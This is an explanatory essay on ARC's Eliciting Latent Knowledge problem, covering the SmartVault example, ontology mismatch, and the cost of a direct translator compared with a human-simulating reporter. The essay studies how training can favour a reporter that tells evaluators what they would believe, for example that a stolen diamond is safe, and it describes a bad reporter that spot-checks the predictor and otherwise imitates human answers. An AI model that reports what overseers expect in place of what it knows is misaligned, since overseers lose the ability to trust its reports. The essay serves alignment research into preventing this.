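# The cost of translating an AI's world model into human concepts, and how it grows with the difference between them

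## Predictors, reporters and two ways of answering a question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people training it cannot check. Part of the difficulty is that a model trained to predict what will happen may represent the world in terms quite unlike human ones, so its knowledge has to be translated before anyone can use it. The model can also answer questions by imitating what a person would say, which may take less work than translating.

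*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building contains a diamond, a camera, and many sensors and actuators, which combine in too many ways for the owner to operate by hand, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a predictor, a model trained to take the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predict the footage that would follow. The system tries many sequences, people or a second model trained on their judgments evaluate the predicted footage, and the vault carries out the sequence that leads to the best-looking future.

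Now suppose a thief rigs the camera so that it goes on showing the diamond, and then walks off with the diamond. The predicted footage looks perfect. Ask the owner, who has only the footage, whether the diamond is still there, and the answer is yes. The predictor is in a different position, because it is hard to see how it could forecast the output of a rigged camera without representing the rigging somewhere. Whether the diamond is in the room is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the model infers and never observes directly. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it is for a model to "know" such a thing. Their working test is roughly that some feature of the predictor's computation tracks the fact reliably, and that the predictor forecasts better because it does. (More cameras would help for a while, but a system that searches for plans which look good is also,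 in effect, searching for gaps in the sensors.)

A second component, the reporter, is meant to extract this fact. It reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. It is trained on easy scenes, in which a weak AI works the actuators, people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering is clumsy enough for them to spot. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these scenes will still do so when a stronger AI takes over and people can no longer follow what happens.

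### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned to do, and for this one needs some picture of what goes on inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues use a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of a probability model in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Every node carries a rule for how likely its values are, given the nodes that point into it (its parents), and the product of these rules is a probability for every possible state of affairs:

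$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

Running such a net forwards is easy, since one starts at the top and samples each node in turn. Inference, which means working backwards from an observation to its likely causes, can be extremely hard because it may require weighing many different explanations against each other.

In the test case, the predictor and the human each do inference in a Bayes net, and the two nets differ. The researchers don't believe that real neural networks or real people work this way. They argue that a training method that produces honest reporters should also produce one here, and that the simplicity of the case makes it easier to see when a method would fail.

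Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has one node for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A reporter could search these nodes for the diamond, check which of the human's options covers that point, and set the human node to that value. This reporter is the direct translator, which maps the predictor's own representation of a fact to the human concept and reports the result, regardless of the misleading camera image.

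The other reporter, called the human simulator, uses almost none of what is in the predictor. It works out what a human would infer from the opening footage, the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer. When the thief's trick would fool a person, its answer is that the diamond is safe.

If people labelled every training scene correctly, what they would conclude always matches what really happened. The honest reporter and the human simulator then give the same answers and get the same loss (the error score that training minimises), so the training data doesn't favour the honest one. If some labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator, which gets a lower loss by reproducing the mistakes.

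Collecting harder labels rules out some reporters that simulate a human, but not all of them. A person could plan a break-in designed to fool other people and then label the footage using inside knowledge. A reporter that simulates a very thorough human observer, one who checks for every software flaw the planner might have thought of, would still match those labels. AI assistants could extend what people can label by teaching them more about the world, but a reporter that simulates these better-informed people would match the new labels too. Christiano and colleagues still call all of these reporters human simulators. Each fails later than the last, but all of them fail on an attack that exploits something missing from every model people can understand, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under innocuous-looking conditions.

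*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same distinction beyond the diamond example. The paper trains language models under oversight ranging from weak to strong, and uses the distinction to explain why a model's outputs can fit what its evaluator sees while its internal features track something else.

### Writing the mismatch down

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts (variables and the relations between them) that a person or model uses to represent the world. Ontology mismatch is the degree to which a predictor's concepts lack a simple correspondence to human ones.

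The human's model of the world is $W=(S,P,\Omega,O)$. $S$ is the set of possible histories of the world as the human conceives them, such as rigid objects moving about. $P$ is a prior probability over those histories, which covers both how things are likely to start out and how they tend to behave. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and $O$ gives the observation that each history would produce. The AI's model, $W'=(S',P',\Omega,O')$, shares only $\Omega$ with the human's.

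Given a question $q$ and an observation $\omega$, a human infers which histories are likely and reads the answer off them. The human simulator copies this:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

The direct translator does its inference in the AI's model and then needs a correspondence $c: S'\to S$ that turns histories in the AI's terms into histories in human terms:

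$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega))\big).$$

One can also view the human simulator as an indirect correspondence, $c^*(s')=P(s\mid O(s)=O'(s'))$, which maps a history in the AI's model to what a human would conclude from watching it on video. In the theft example, the AI's model contains one history in which the diamond is there and another in which it has been stolen but a hacked camera still shows it. The map $c$ sends the first to "diamond present" and the second to "camera hacked". If the hack is good enough, $c^*$ sends both to "diamond present".

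The map $c$ therefore captures the mismatch between the AI's concepts and the human's. If the AI used human concepts throughout, $c$ would be the identity and no translation would be needed. A big difference in the size or detail of the two models need not matter much. The predictor with a node for every point in space has vastly more variables than the human's model, yet a short loop can map its variables to the diamond's location. Translation is difficult when $c$ has no short form. When ARC announced the report, it called learning to map between the two models the core difficulty.

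Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise account of what functions like $c$ should do, or of why one should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the AI's model and the human's both predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, so one could in principle translate from the AI's model to reality and from there to the human's. They also consider only questions, such as whether the diamond has gone, that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what had happened. If people explain influenza by miasma and the AI explains it by viruses, the right answer to "was there miasma at the party?" is unclear, and they set such cases aside.

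The idea of such a map is older than ELK. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal refers to the movement of atoms and which then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. He proposed carrying the goal over by a map from the new model's states to the old one's, chosen so that each model could simulate the other and both predicted similar sensory data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up the general problem in work including Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), and it became known as "ontology identification". The standard example, set out in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an AI told to make as much diamond as possible. Christiano and colleagues credit this work and moved the question from an agent's goals to a trained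 model's answers. They also think de Blanc's criterion fails on their own example, because human-level predictions are the same for a rigged vault that looks safe as for one that is safe, so the best-scoring map is again $c^*$, which sends the rigged vault to "safe".

### How concepts can fail to line up

The usual example of a mismatch comes from physics. People think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI represents atoms, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI represents vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues think this kind of mismatch is useful for toy examples but not very likely. They give little argument for that, and the article on Arbital gives a better one. An agent with limited computing power would not model an aeroplane atom by atom. It would model the wings when reasoning about aerodynamics and the atoms when reasoning about chemistry.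 The most efficient way to represent a diamond would probably change long before any discovery about what diamonds are ultimately made of.

If the physics case did arise, they expect it to be comparatively easy, for two reasons. Human science is good at working out how new, lower-level structures implement familiar ones, so ordinary research might find the translation with less effort than training a network would take. A suitable regulariser would also probably favour the correct translation. A regulariser is a penalty added in training to favour some solutions, such as short or fast ones, over others that fit the data equally well.

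A predictor might also use higher-level concepts that people lack. The report's example is an AI that makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology, with no variable for what an individual person wants or believes. Its principles would still have implications for individuals, and it should predict well what they will say. But deriving an honest statement about one person's beliefs from those principles could take a lot of work, and the human simulator would remain an alternative.

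The authors worried by far the most about "messy" mismatch, which fits neither description and may involve nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction. They suggest that an AI's rules for how to think might be tangled up with its beliefs about particular things, or that it might reason directly from a web of correlations with no hierarchy. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers could recognise some structures inside large language models, but much remained opaque. This evidence is fairly thin, since the opacity may only mean that nobody has found the right description yet. The authors themselves call it plausible that models mostly use human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, would explain why. It is also awkward that they can say least about the mismatch they fear most. It is hard to estimate the length of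 a translation from concepts that nobody can describe.

### What "cheap" means

Description length is the number of bits needed to write a reporter down, given the predictor. Because the predictor is given, a reporter can refer to its 38th node without using bits to describe how the predictor computes it. In the theory behind this measure, as Soares sets it out, a program that takes $n$ bits to specify has a prior weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can calculate the shortest description of a real reporter, so trainers have to use substitutes. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of the reporter's squared parameters in their sketch, but concede that this is probably not the most realistic choice.

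Running time is the computation a reporter needs to answer one question. A reporter with a short description can have a long running time, and vice versa. The loop over coordinates takes a few lines to write, but in a predictor with $10^{13}$ nodes it might visit an enormous number of them before finding the diamond. A giant table of stored answers has a long description, but looking up an answer in it is quick.

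Finding the reporter also takes labelled examples and search. Suppose that the diamond is in the room exactly when the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor are equal. A reporter that compares them would be tiny and almost instantaneous, but someone who did not know which two nodes to compare would face about $5\times10^{25}$ pairs in a net of $10^{13}$ nodes. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, improves a model by small steps rather than trying pairs one by one, but nothing guarantees that those steps lead to the right pair. A related point, from Arbital, is that one can know precisely what diamond is, carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and have no idea where to look for it inside a given model. The more examples a reporter needs, the more accurate the labels must be. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate any error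 rate well below one in 10,000, whereas getting a billion examples without a mistake requires an error rate of around one in a billion. They expect the hardest cases to need a lot of data, because in those cases the honest reporter is complicated relative to the predictor.

The significance of each of these costs also depends on the comparison. To judge whether honest reporting is practical, we compare the translator with the predictor. The report's goal is a system that takes a similar amount of computation to train as the predictor alone and runs in similar time, ideally with an overhead that grows more slowly than the predictor's own computation. A translator with a billion parameters would add very little to a predictor with a trillion, but would be impractically large for one with a million. Which reporter a penalty on size will select depends instead on the translator's size relative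 to the human simulator's, regardless of the predictor's size. The human simulator's size depends mainly on how complicated the human model is.

The direct translator can be much smaller than the predictor and still be larger than the human simulator. In an invented example, the human simulator needs $10^9$ parameters, and the translator needs the square root of the number in the predictor. If the predictor has $10^{12}$ parameters, the translator needs a million, a thousandth of what the human simulator needs. If the predictor has $10^{20}$, the translator needs ten billion, which is one ten-billionth of the predictor's size but ten times the human simulator's. The translator becomes the larger of the two once the predictor exceeds $10^{18}$ parameters. Christiano and colleagues are most pessimistic about cases where the translation is more complex than the predictor itself, because a reporter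 with that much freedom could produce the structure its evaluators hoped to find even if the predictor lacks it.

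## The case that honest translation outgrows imitation

Direct translation seems at first to be simpler than imitating a human. A human simulator has to contain a human model of the world, including its concepts and the relations among them, plus a procedure for inferring causes from a video. A direct translator only needs functions that pick out human concepts in the predictor's state. It can leave out everything people know about how thieves behave around diamonds, because the predictor has already worked out what happened. A training penalty on complexity might therefore be enough to favour the direct translator.

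One can increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds, or even for a single fixed question. The translator then needs only a few concepts, while the human simulator still needs almost the entire human model, because a person's judgment about one diamond can draw on anything the person knows. Christiano and colleagues suggest that even one trustworthy narrow reporter might be useful, because trainers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

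Their objection is that the predictor may be very big. Roughly, the two reporters cost

$$C_{\text{sim}}=C(\text{human model})+C(\text{inference procedure})+C(\text{reading off the video}),$$

$$C_{\text{trans}}=\sum_{i\in K}C(f_i\mid\text{predictor}),$$

where $K$ is the set of human concepts that the questions involve, and $f_i$ is the function that computes concept $i$ from the predictor's state. Nothing in the first line depends on how the predictor works inside. The reporter has to find the predicted video, but the predictor outputs that anyway. So if we make the predictor larger and stranger, $C_{\text{sim}}$ stays where it was, while each $f_i$ may have to combine more of the predictor's variables in more complicated ways. If even one $f_i$ keeps growing without limit, it eventually costs more than the human simulator. Asking fewer kinds of question removes terms from the sum but does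 nothing to stop the remaining ones from growing. The crossover point is the degree of mismatch beyond which the translator costs more.

The doubtful step is the claim that $f_i$ grows. ARC says only that there is no obvious upper bound on how complicated the translator could become. That is enough for ARC's method, a kind of game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train a model and a "breaker" describes a world in which it would fail. The breaker's world has to be coherent but needn't be likely, so the argument defeats a plain complexity penalty unless somebody finds a bound. To serve as a forecast about real systems, the argument would also need evidence that $f_i$ does grow, and fast enough to matter.

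The authors also expect real systems to reach the crossover at a larger size than tidy ones. In their caricature, a method that works for Bayes nets of up to $10^9$ parameters might keep working for a realistic, messy AI of up to $10^{12}$, because most of the AI's parameters would not belong to a single model in which it does inference.

### Counting people through layers of physics

To show how an $f_i$ might grow, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world in low-level physics and a translator that must report how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator must recognise which arrangements of bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator must first work out which molecules form which bodies. Atoms would add another layer, and fields would add one more. With each layer, the function from the predictor's variables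 to the number of people plausibly becomes more complex.

The example supports growth in running time much better than growth in description length. The layers compose, so the length of the whole translation is at most about the sum of the lengths of its parts. The lower parts may be quite short, because atoms form molecules by the same rules everywhere and a translator needs to state those rules only once. The long part is probably the last one, which says what counts as a person, and a predictor that used rigid bodies would have needed that part too. Running time could grow much more, since a human body contains something like $10^{28}$ atoms and the translator might have to visit each of them.

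The authors don't rely heavily on the example. They call it not particularly realistic and concede that it could not be scaled indefinitely, because the physical world has only finite complexity. If translation levels off before it becomes as demanding as simulating a human, there is no crossover. They reply that other kinds of mismatch could also make translation more complicated, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing deep learning models, whose inner workings look complex. The point about existing models has the same weakness as their evidence for "messy" mismatch.

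### The Game of Life version

An appendix to the same report makes the argument more precise by setting it in the Game of Life, a toy universe devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

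The predictor in this example has learned these rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. After each observation, the predictor discards the conflicting histories and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

The people in this universe see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain what they see with a short table of object types, which gives each type's size, behaviour and origin. Anything they can't identify goes into one of two catch-all categories, "active" and "stable". An object of type D, for instance, has five cells and moves diagonally, and "active" regions emit one on 2% of steps. (Life enthusiasts call this pattern a glider.) People have never seen D's shape, but they know it by the moving difference of five in their counts.

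Now suppose someone asks for the probability that a certain place contains a D at a certain time. In the notation used earlier, where $s'$ is a history in the AI's model, $\omega$ is the observation and $O'$ gives what each history would look like to a person, the translator's answer is

$$\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid\omega)\;\mathbf{1}[s'\text{ has D's cell pattern at that place and time}],$$

and the human simulator's answer is

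$$\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid\omega)\;P(\text{D is there}\mid O'(s')).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the translator checks the cells directly. The human simulator computes the counts a person would see in each history, and then how confident those counts would make the person that a D was there. If a different arrangement of cells produced the same counts, the human simulator would give the wrong answer but the translator would not.

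Each reporter has one long part. The translator needs a dictionary that gives the cell pattern for every human object type. Writing down a pattern of $n$ cells takes space proportional to $n$, so the dictionary grows linearly with object size. The human simulator needs the human table and its probabilities, which Christiano and colleagues assume grow more slowly than $n$. This assumption seems safe. If an object gets bigger but otherwise behaves as before, only the number in the table's size column changes, and writing the number $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits.

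They make a parallel argument about running time. To check whether a pattern is present, the translator has to compare every cell, which takes time proportional to $n$. The human simulator has to check whether a hypothesis about objects fits the observed counts. They assume that if human objects were larger, human observations would be correspondingly coarser, so this work would also grow more slowly than $n$. One could make a different assumption about how well people see in this hypothetical universe. They conclude only that, for large enough objects, the translator could be both longer and slower than the human simulator.

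### Where the costs might cross

The appendix has no numbers, so here are some invented ones for description length. Suppose people have ten kinds of object, each a pattern of $n$ cells, and that the dictionary spends one bit on each cell. The translator then costs $10n$ bits. Suppose the human model costs $10{,}000+100\sqrt n$ bits, which is a large fixed amount plus a part that grows with the objects, but more slowly than they do. The costs are equal when

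$$10n=10{,}000+100\sqrt n,$$

which happens near $n=1{,}370$. If the reporter only has to recognise one kind of object, the left-hand side falls to $n$. The right-hand side stays the same, since the human simulator still needs the whole human model, and the crossover moves out to about $n=26{,}000$.

| Cells per object | Translator, ten concepts (bits) | Translator, one concept (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
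|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 11,000 |
| 1,370 | 13,700 | 1,370 | 13,700 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 26,180 | 261,800 | 26,180 | 26,180 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 110,000 |

Asking narrower questions that need a tenth as many concepts moves the crossover out by a factor of about 19. That delay is worthwhile, but it can't remove the crossover, because any straight line that rises from zero eventually overtakes a constant plus a square root.

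All of this assumes that the dictionary grows linearly, which need not be true. Suppose each large object is a 100-cell tile repeated many times. Describing a million-cell object then takes about 100 bits for the tile and 14 for the number of repetitions, 10,000. Ten such concepts take around 1,140 bits, while the human simulator takes 110,000. Larger objects only widen the gap, so the dictionary never becomes longer than the simulator.

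Sublinear growth doesn't guarantee that the translator will keep taking fewer bits than the human simulator, because the simulator also grows sublinearly. If each of ten patterns takes $5\sqrt n$ bits, the translator takes $50\sqrt n$, which is always less than the simulator's $10{,}000+100\sqrt n$. If each takes $20\sqrt n$, the translator takes $200\sqrt n$, which is more than the simulator once $n$ exceeds $10{,}000$. The outcome depends on both growth rates, and the Game of Life example doesn't give either one for real concepts.

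People form concepts of things that persist, move about and turn up repeatedly, and such things tend to have short descriptions. A simple counting argument favours the linear assumption, but it is about random arrangements, which people don't form concepts of. There are $2^n$ ways to fill in $n$ cells and far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one arrangement in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the plain list of cells.

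The human table in the example contains a fairly good reason to doubt linear growth. Active regions emit an object of type E on 0.1% of steps. Someone who can run a random process can specify anything it produces with probability $p$ in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is about 10 bits for E. Instructions such as "run the rules on random debris, collect whatever flies out, and take the type that appears this often" add a fixed number of bits. The total doesn't depend on the size of the pattern, so the shortest description of any object that arises regularly from the predictor's own rules may hardly grow.

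The significance of this is limited, because such a description, though short, requires a great deal of computation, and it doesn't cover objects that don't arise on their own.

Training may not reward a short program either. A penalty on squared parameters grows with whatever the reporter stores, so a network that holds the whole pattern in its weights is penalized for all of it, even if a short program could generate the pattern. Linear growth is therefore plausible for the penalties that trainers can actually apply, but much less plausible for the length of the shortest possible description. A concept such as "person" is harder than anything in the table because it covers an enormous family of arrangements rather than a fixed pattern.

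The running-time half of the argument has a similar weakness, because matching can take far less than linear time. A reporter that compares cells one at a time can stop at the first mismatch, which in a region of random cells usually comes almost at once. It needn't check every cell of a true match either. If a lookalike differs from the real pattern in a tenth of its cells, a check of 100 cells chosen at random will miss the difference about three times in 100,000, whether the pattern has a thousand cells or a billion. Such sampling is unreliable, however, against a forger who changes only a few cells.

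### When the predictor already models people

A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it needs a model of how people think. The reporter may be able to reuse that model, whereas the argument so far has assumed that the human simulator needs its own. Christiano and colleagues think some reuse is almost inevitable if trainers develop the predictor and reporter together.

This makes the human simulator much shorter. Suppose that, in the invented example, 500 bits of instructions are enough to call up the predictor's model of human judgment. The human simulator is then 500 bits long however large the objects are. A translator with ten concepts becomes longer than the simulator beyond 50 cells per object, rather than 1,370, and a translator with one concept becomes longer beyond 500 cells, rather than 26,000. Imitation may also become faster. If the predictor has already computed the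 vault owner's beliefs to forecast the owner's next action, the reporter can look up the answer.

Somewhat surprisingly, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets aside the case where the reporter borrows the predictor's model of people. Christiano's own earlier writing had treated borrowing as the main example, as had a discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, at least implicitly. The paper gives two reasons for the change. First, a training method that stops the reporter from borrowing a model of people doesn't stop it from building its own, which may still be simpler than translating. A method that handles this second case has to rely on something other than simplicity, and in most other respects the two kinds of human simulator behave alike, so the paper treats the case where the reporter builds its own model as the harder problem. Second, that case is a more general counterexample, because it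 applies to predictors in any domain, including those that never model people.

Both are good reasons if the aim is a training method that works in every case. They are less helpful for estimating when the crossover will arrive. Large language models learn from an immense amount of human writing, so the borrowed model is surely the realistic case for them. Any estimate that assumes the human simulator must build a complete human model from scratch will therefore put the crossover too late.

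The paper considers one way that borrowing might also help the translator. A predictor that contains people can't be extremely simple, and some proposed remedies struggle only when the predictor is simple. The paper also gives a reason to doubt this. Both reporters account equally well for the part of the predictor that deals with people, so any advantage for the translator would have to come from the rest.

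The predictor's model of people who know what happened may already contain some of the dictionary the translator needs. To predict what the thief will tell an accomplice, the predictor has to connect the fact that the diamond is in the thief's bag with the words a person would use for it. It is unclear how much work this saves the translator, but it would help least with facts that nobody in the scene knows.

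### Cost relative to the predictor

These arguments leave open whether the translator's cost is high relative to the predictor's. In a later online discussion, Christiano said he thinks the translator's cost can grow without limit, but doubts that it can become arbitrarily large relative to the predictor's. It might stay at 0.1% of the predictor's cost, for example, and so become enormous only when the predictor is enormous.

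His reason has to do with what counts as knowledge. If the predictor "knows" only those facts that it uses to make better forecasts, then the computation that tracks each fact is already inside it. There is some hope, then, of a bound like

$$C(\text{translator})\lesssim C(\text{predictor})+C(\text{human model}).$$

A bound of this kind wouldn't make the complexity penalty work, because the penalty compares the translator with the human simulator, not the predictor. The bound would show that honest reporting remains feasible, provided that something other than a preference for simplicity selects it.

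One can object that people will ask about things the predictor has never computed. It may represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without having computed whether the diamond is inside, or a row of dominoes without having computed how they fall. Comparing two sets of coordinates is easy, but there is no general limit to how long such calculations can get.

Translation is easier if the reporter only has to report what the predictor actually uses, but this narrower requirement may leave out the question the owner cares about. Once a thief has rigged the camera to show a diamond forever, what happens behind the screen may make no difference to the footage. A predictor that only forecasts footage then has no use for the diamond's location, so under a definition of knowledge limited to what the predictor uses, the location doesn't count as part of its knowledge. A definition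 that keeps translation easy therefore has to be chosen carefully, and nobody has yet stated one precisely.

The bound also seems to conflict with the ELK report. Christiano and colleagues say that the reporter is apparently much simpler than the predictor in the typical case, but they worry most about cases where identifying a human concept is more complex than the whole predictor. Those cases seem impossible if the predictor's cost limits the translator's.

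A predictor can be simple to describe but take a lot of computation to run. In the Game of Life, the rules fit in a table with 18 entries, one for each combination of a cell's state (alive or dead) and its number of live neighbours (zero to eight). At one bit per entry, that is 18 bits. The translator's dictionary for ten objects of 1,370 cells each takes 13,700 bits, which is hundreds of times longer. But a predictor that tracks a grid of $10^{12}$ cells has to update every cell at every step, which takes far more computation than matching ten patterns at one location. Christiano's doubt is about computation, and the report's worst case is most naturally about description length, so both can be right.

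The paper acknowledges that this case is special, because it requires a predictor that applies the same few rules over and over. Such a predictor also needs a lot of information about how the world is likely to start out, including which arrangements of atoms make up people in rooms. With this information, the predictor is no longer simple, and the translator may be able to refer to the information. The paper also notes that the predictor might avoid this by describing a still simpler starting point from which people evolve. It doesn't treat the need for starting conditions as a solution to the problem, but it doesn't regard the question as completely settled.

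### Yudkowsky's stronger claim

The argument so far requires only that translation be longer or slower than simulating a person. Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and calls it "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example is GPT-3, then a two-year-old language model. He says nobody knew what it was thinking, partly because its numbers were opaque. But he thinks that even someone who could see past the numbers would very likely find little that translates well into human thought.

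In another item on the list, Yudkowsky argues that words trace only the surface of human thinking, and that what lies underneath is not in any dataset. He concludes that imitating human text probably can't produce a powerful system unless the system comes to contain something intelligent enough to figure people out. If he is right about this and about alien concepts, the gap in difficulty between translation and imitation widens, because alien concepts make translation harder and a good internal model of people makes imitation easier.

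However, *AGI Ruin* offers very little argument that an AI's concepts would be alien. Nobody could read GPT-3's thoughts, but this is equally compatible with GPT-3 having familiar thoughts in an unfamiliar code.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth, who expects the natural abstraction hypothesis to hold, tried to work out what follows if Yudkowsky is right. In the extreme version, a faithful translation of human concepts into the AI's internal language would be too long to fit in the system. Wentworth thinks it more realistic that a translation exists but is long, so instilling it would require very high precision. On this reading, the AI's concepts also become more alien as systems become more powerful. The complexity argument depends on this relationship but does not establish it. Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%.

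In a reply underneath, Yudkowsky makes a much narrower claim than the original. He expects noticeable overlap with human concepts where an AI is only predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things. He expects the largest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals as well as on the environment. His example is "easy to understand". An AI with nothing like effort might lack that category and instead sort problems by how well they yield to seven different kinds of method, though he adds that this particular concept may be general enough to have a counterpart. He also guesses that his disagreement with Wentworth is less about overlap in concepts than about whether machine learning can reliably point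 an AI at an intended goal, even when a reasonably small translation exists.

This concedes a lot in the SmartVault case, because whether a diamond is in a room is a fact about the natural world, where Yudkowsky himself expects an AI's concepts to be closest to ours. His worry applies more strongly to human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), both of which he describes as heavily reflective. He would expect translations to be longest for these questions, which go well beyond the matters of fact that Christiano and colleagues set out to elicit.

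## The case that training can keep translation the cheaper option

The crossover argument compares a translator that gets longer as the predictor grows with a human simulator whose length stays the same. Running time favors the simulator less clearly, because inference can be very slow and the translator can reuse what the predictor already inferred to forecast the video. The simulator has to do inference afresh in the human's model. Christiano and colleagues thought the translator's advantage might last, because a bigger predictor can solve harder inference problems and so may save the translator more computation.

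To benefit from this, trainers need a penalty that rewards it. Training then minimises

$$\text{error in answers}+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With correct labels, the error is the same for both reporters, so the penalty decides between them. To defeat a penalty, ARC's breaker needs a case in which some kind of human simulator scores lower.

### Penalising running time

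Suppose that it takes a trillion steps to work out what happened in a scene, although the person who staged it can explain it in a sentence. If the predictor has already taken those steps, the translator only has to find the answer among the predictor's variables, while the human simulator has to take about a trillion steps of its own.

The translator's time also grows with the predictor, which would be enough to defeat the penalty if the human simulator's time were constant. But exact inference in a realistic human model is intractable, so the human simulator has to approximate it as well as it can, and the time this takes depends on how hard the scenes are.

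The counterexample is a training set whose questions aren't very hard. If a modest amount of inference answers all of them correctly, the human simulator takes roughly constant time, and with a large enough predictor, translation is slower than simulating the human. Making the scenes as hard as possible doesn't help either. If the answer depends on an encrypted message, neither the predictor nor the human simulator can decrypt it, so the predictor has no answer to translate.

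The useful scenes are therefore those that the predictor can solve but that the reporter would need a lot of computation to solve again, and the labellers must have the right answer from some other source. The human simulator must also have no better way to save time, such as copying one intermediate result from the predictor and imitating a person for the rest. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones, and left open whether a clever dataset could get round it. But as the predictor grows and translation slows down, the scenes would have to get harder at least as fast, and the labellers would still need to know what happened in them.

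### Penalising late-computed variables

A predictor computes the predicted video last. The human simulator needs that video, but the translator needs only the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. Trainers could let the reporter choose which variables to read and penalize it for all the computation that produced them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation, or it could read the predictor's inputs and redo the whole prediction.

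Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips much later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because the owner's belief depends on that.

In other cases, the predictor works out what the human will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a thief might first tamper with the camera so well that no clue will ever reach the owner, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the predictor can already conclude that the owner will think the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will believe it is. Here it would answer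 before the predictor works out whether the thief takes the diamond. If the predictor has used 10 units of computation by then and needs another 1,000 to do so, this shortcut takes about a hundredth as much computation as the honest answer. It also does just as well in training, where people's beliefs are always true.

This reporter still does a lot of honest translation, because it also searches for arguments about the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues hoped to recover that translation. A training process would find instructions for people, who would use them with AI assistance to try to score well under the same penalty. The instructions might include both the translation and the shortcuts, and people could then drop the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to force bad reporters to contain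 a translation.

### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A translator that finds the diamond by comparing two particular nodes will produce gibberish when connected to a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. A human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that stores the video in the same place. Trainers could therefore penalise a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with. Roughly, a reporter "works" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions.

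Nobody can count these predictors, so the proposed algorithm searches for the simplest one. Write $C(P)$ for the complexity of the real predictor, $C(R)$ for that of the reporter, and $A(R)$ for that of the simplest predictor that works with the reporter. The penalty is then

$$C(R)+C(P)-A(R).$$

A translator depends on many details of the real predictor, so $A(R)$ is large and offsets much of the translator's complexity. The translator's parameters describe how human concepts appear in the predictor, so they also partly describe the predictor itself.

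The offset has a limit. The real predictor itself works with the reporter, so $A(R)$ can't exceed $C(P)$. A translator $T$ can beat a human simulator $H$ only if

$$C(T)-C(H)<C(P).$$

In the invented Game of Life figures, the translator needs 100,000 bits for ten concepts of 10,000 cells each, and the human simulator needs 20,000. To be the shorter option, the translator needs an offset of more than 80,000 bits, but the rules of the game take only 18. Christiano and colleagues describe a bad reporter that exploits this. It carries a copy of the predictor's description and makes a few random spot checks to test whether the predictor matches. If the predictor doesn't match, the reporter outputs nonsense. Otherwise, it imitates a human. The reporter works with only one predictor, and when that predictor is simple to describe, the copy takes almost no bits.

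This penalty looks much better when the predictor is far more complex than the reporter, which they think is the typical case. For simple predictors, they suggest compressing the reporter as well. For instance, if a predictor represents the world as quarks, the reporter might specify only that diamond is a rare, hard, sparkly configuration of quarks found in the earth's mantle. A search would then find the configuration that fits. A few facts may be enough to identify diamond, so this description could be much shorter than a dictionary entry, and shorter than everything people know about diamonds. But "whatever makes people think there is a diamond" may fit the same facts, and the reporter would need a simple way to exclude it.

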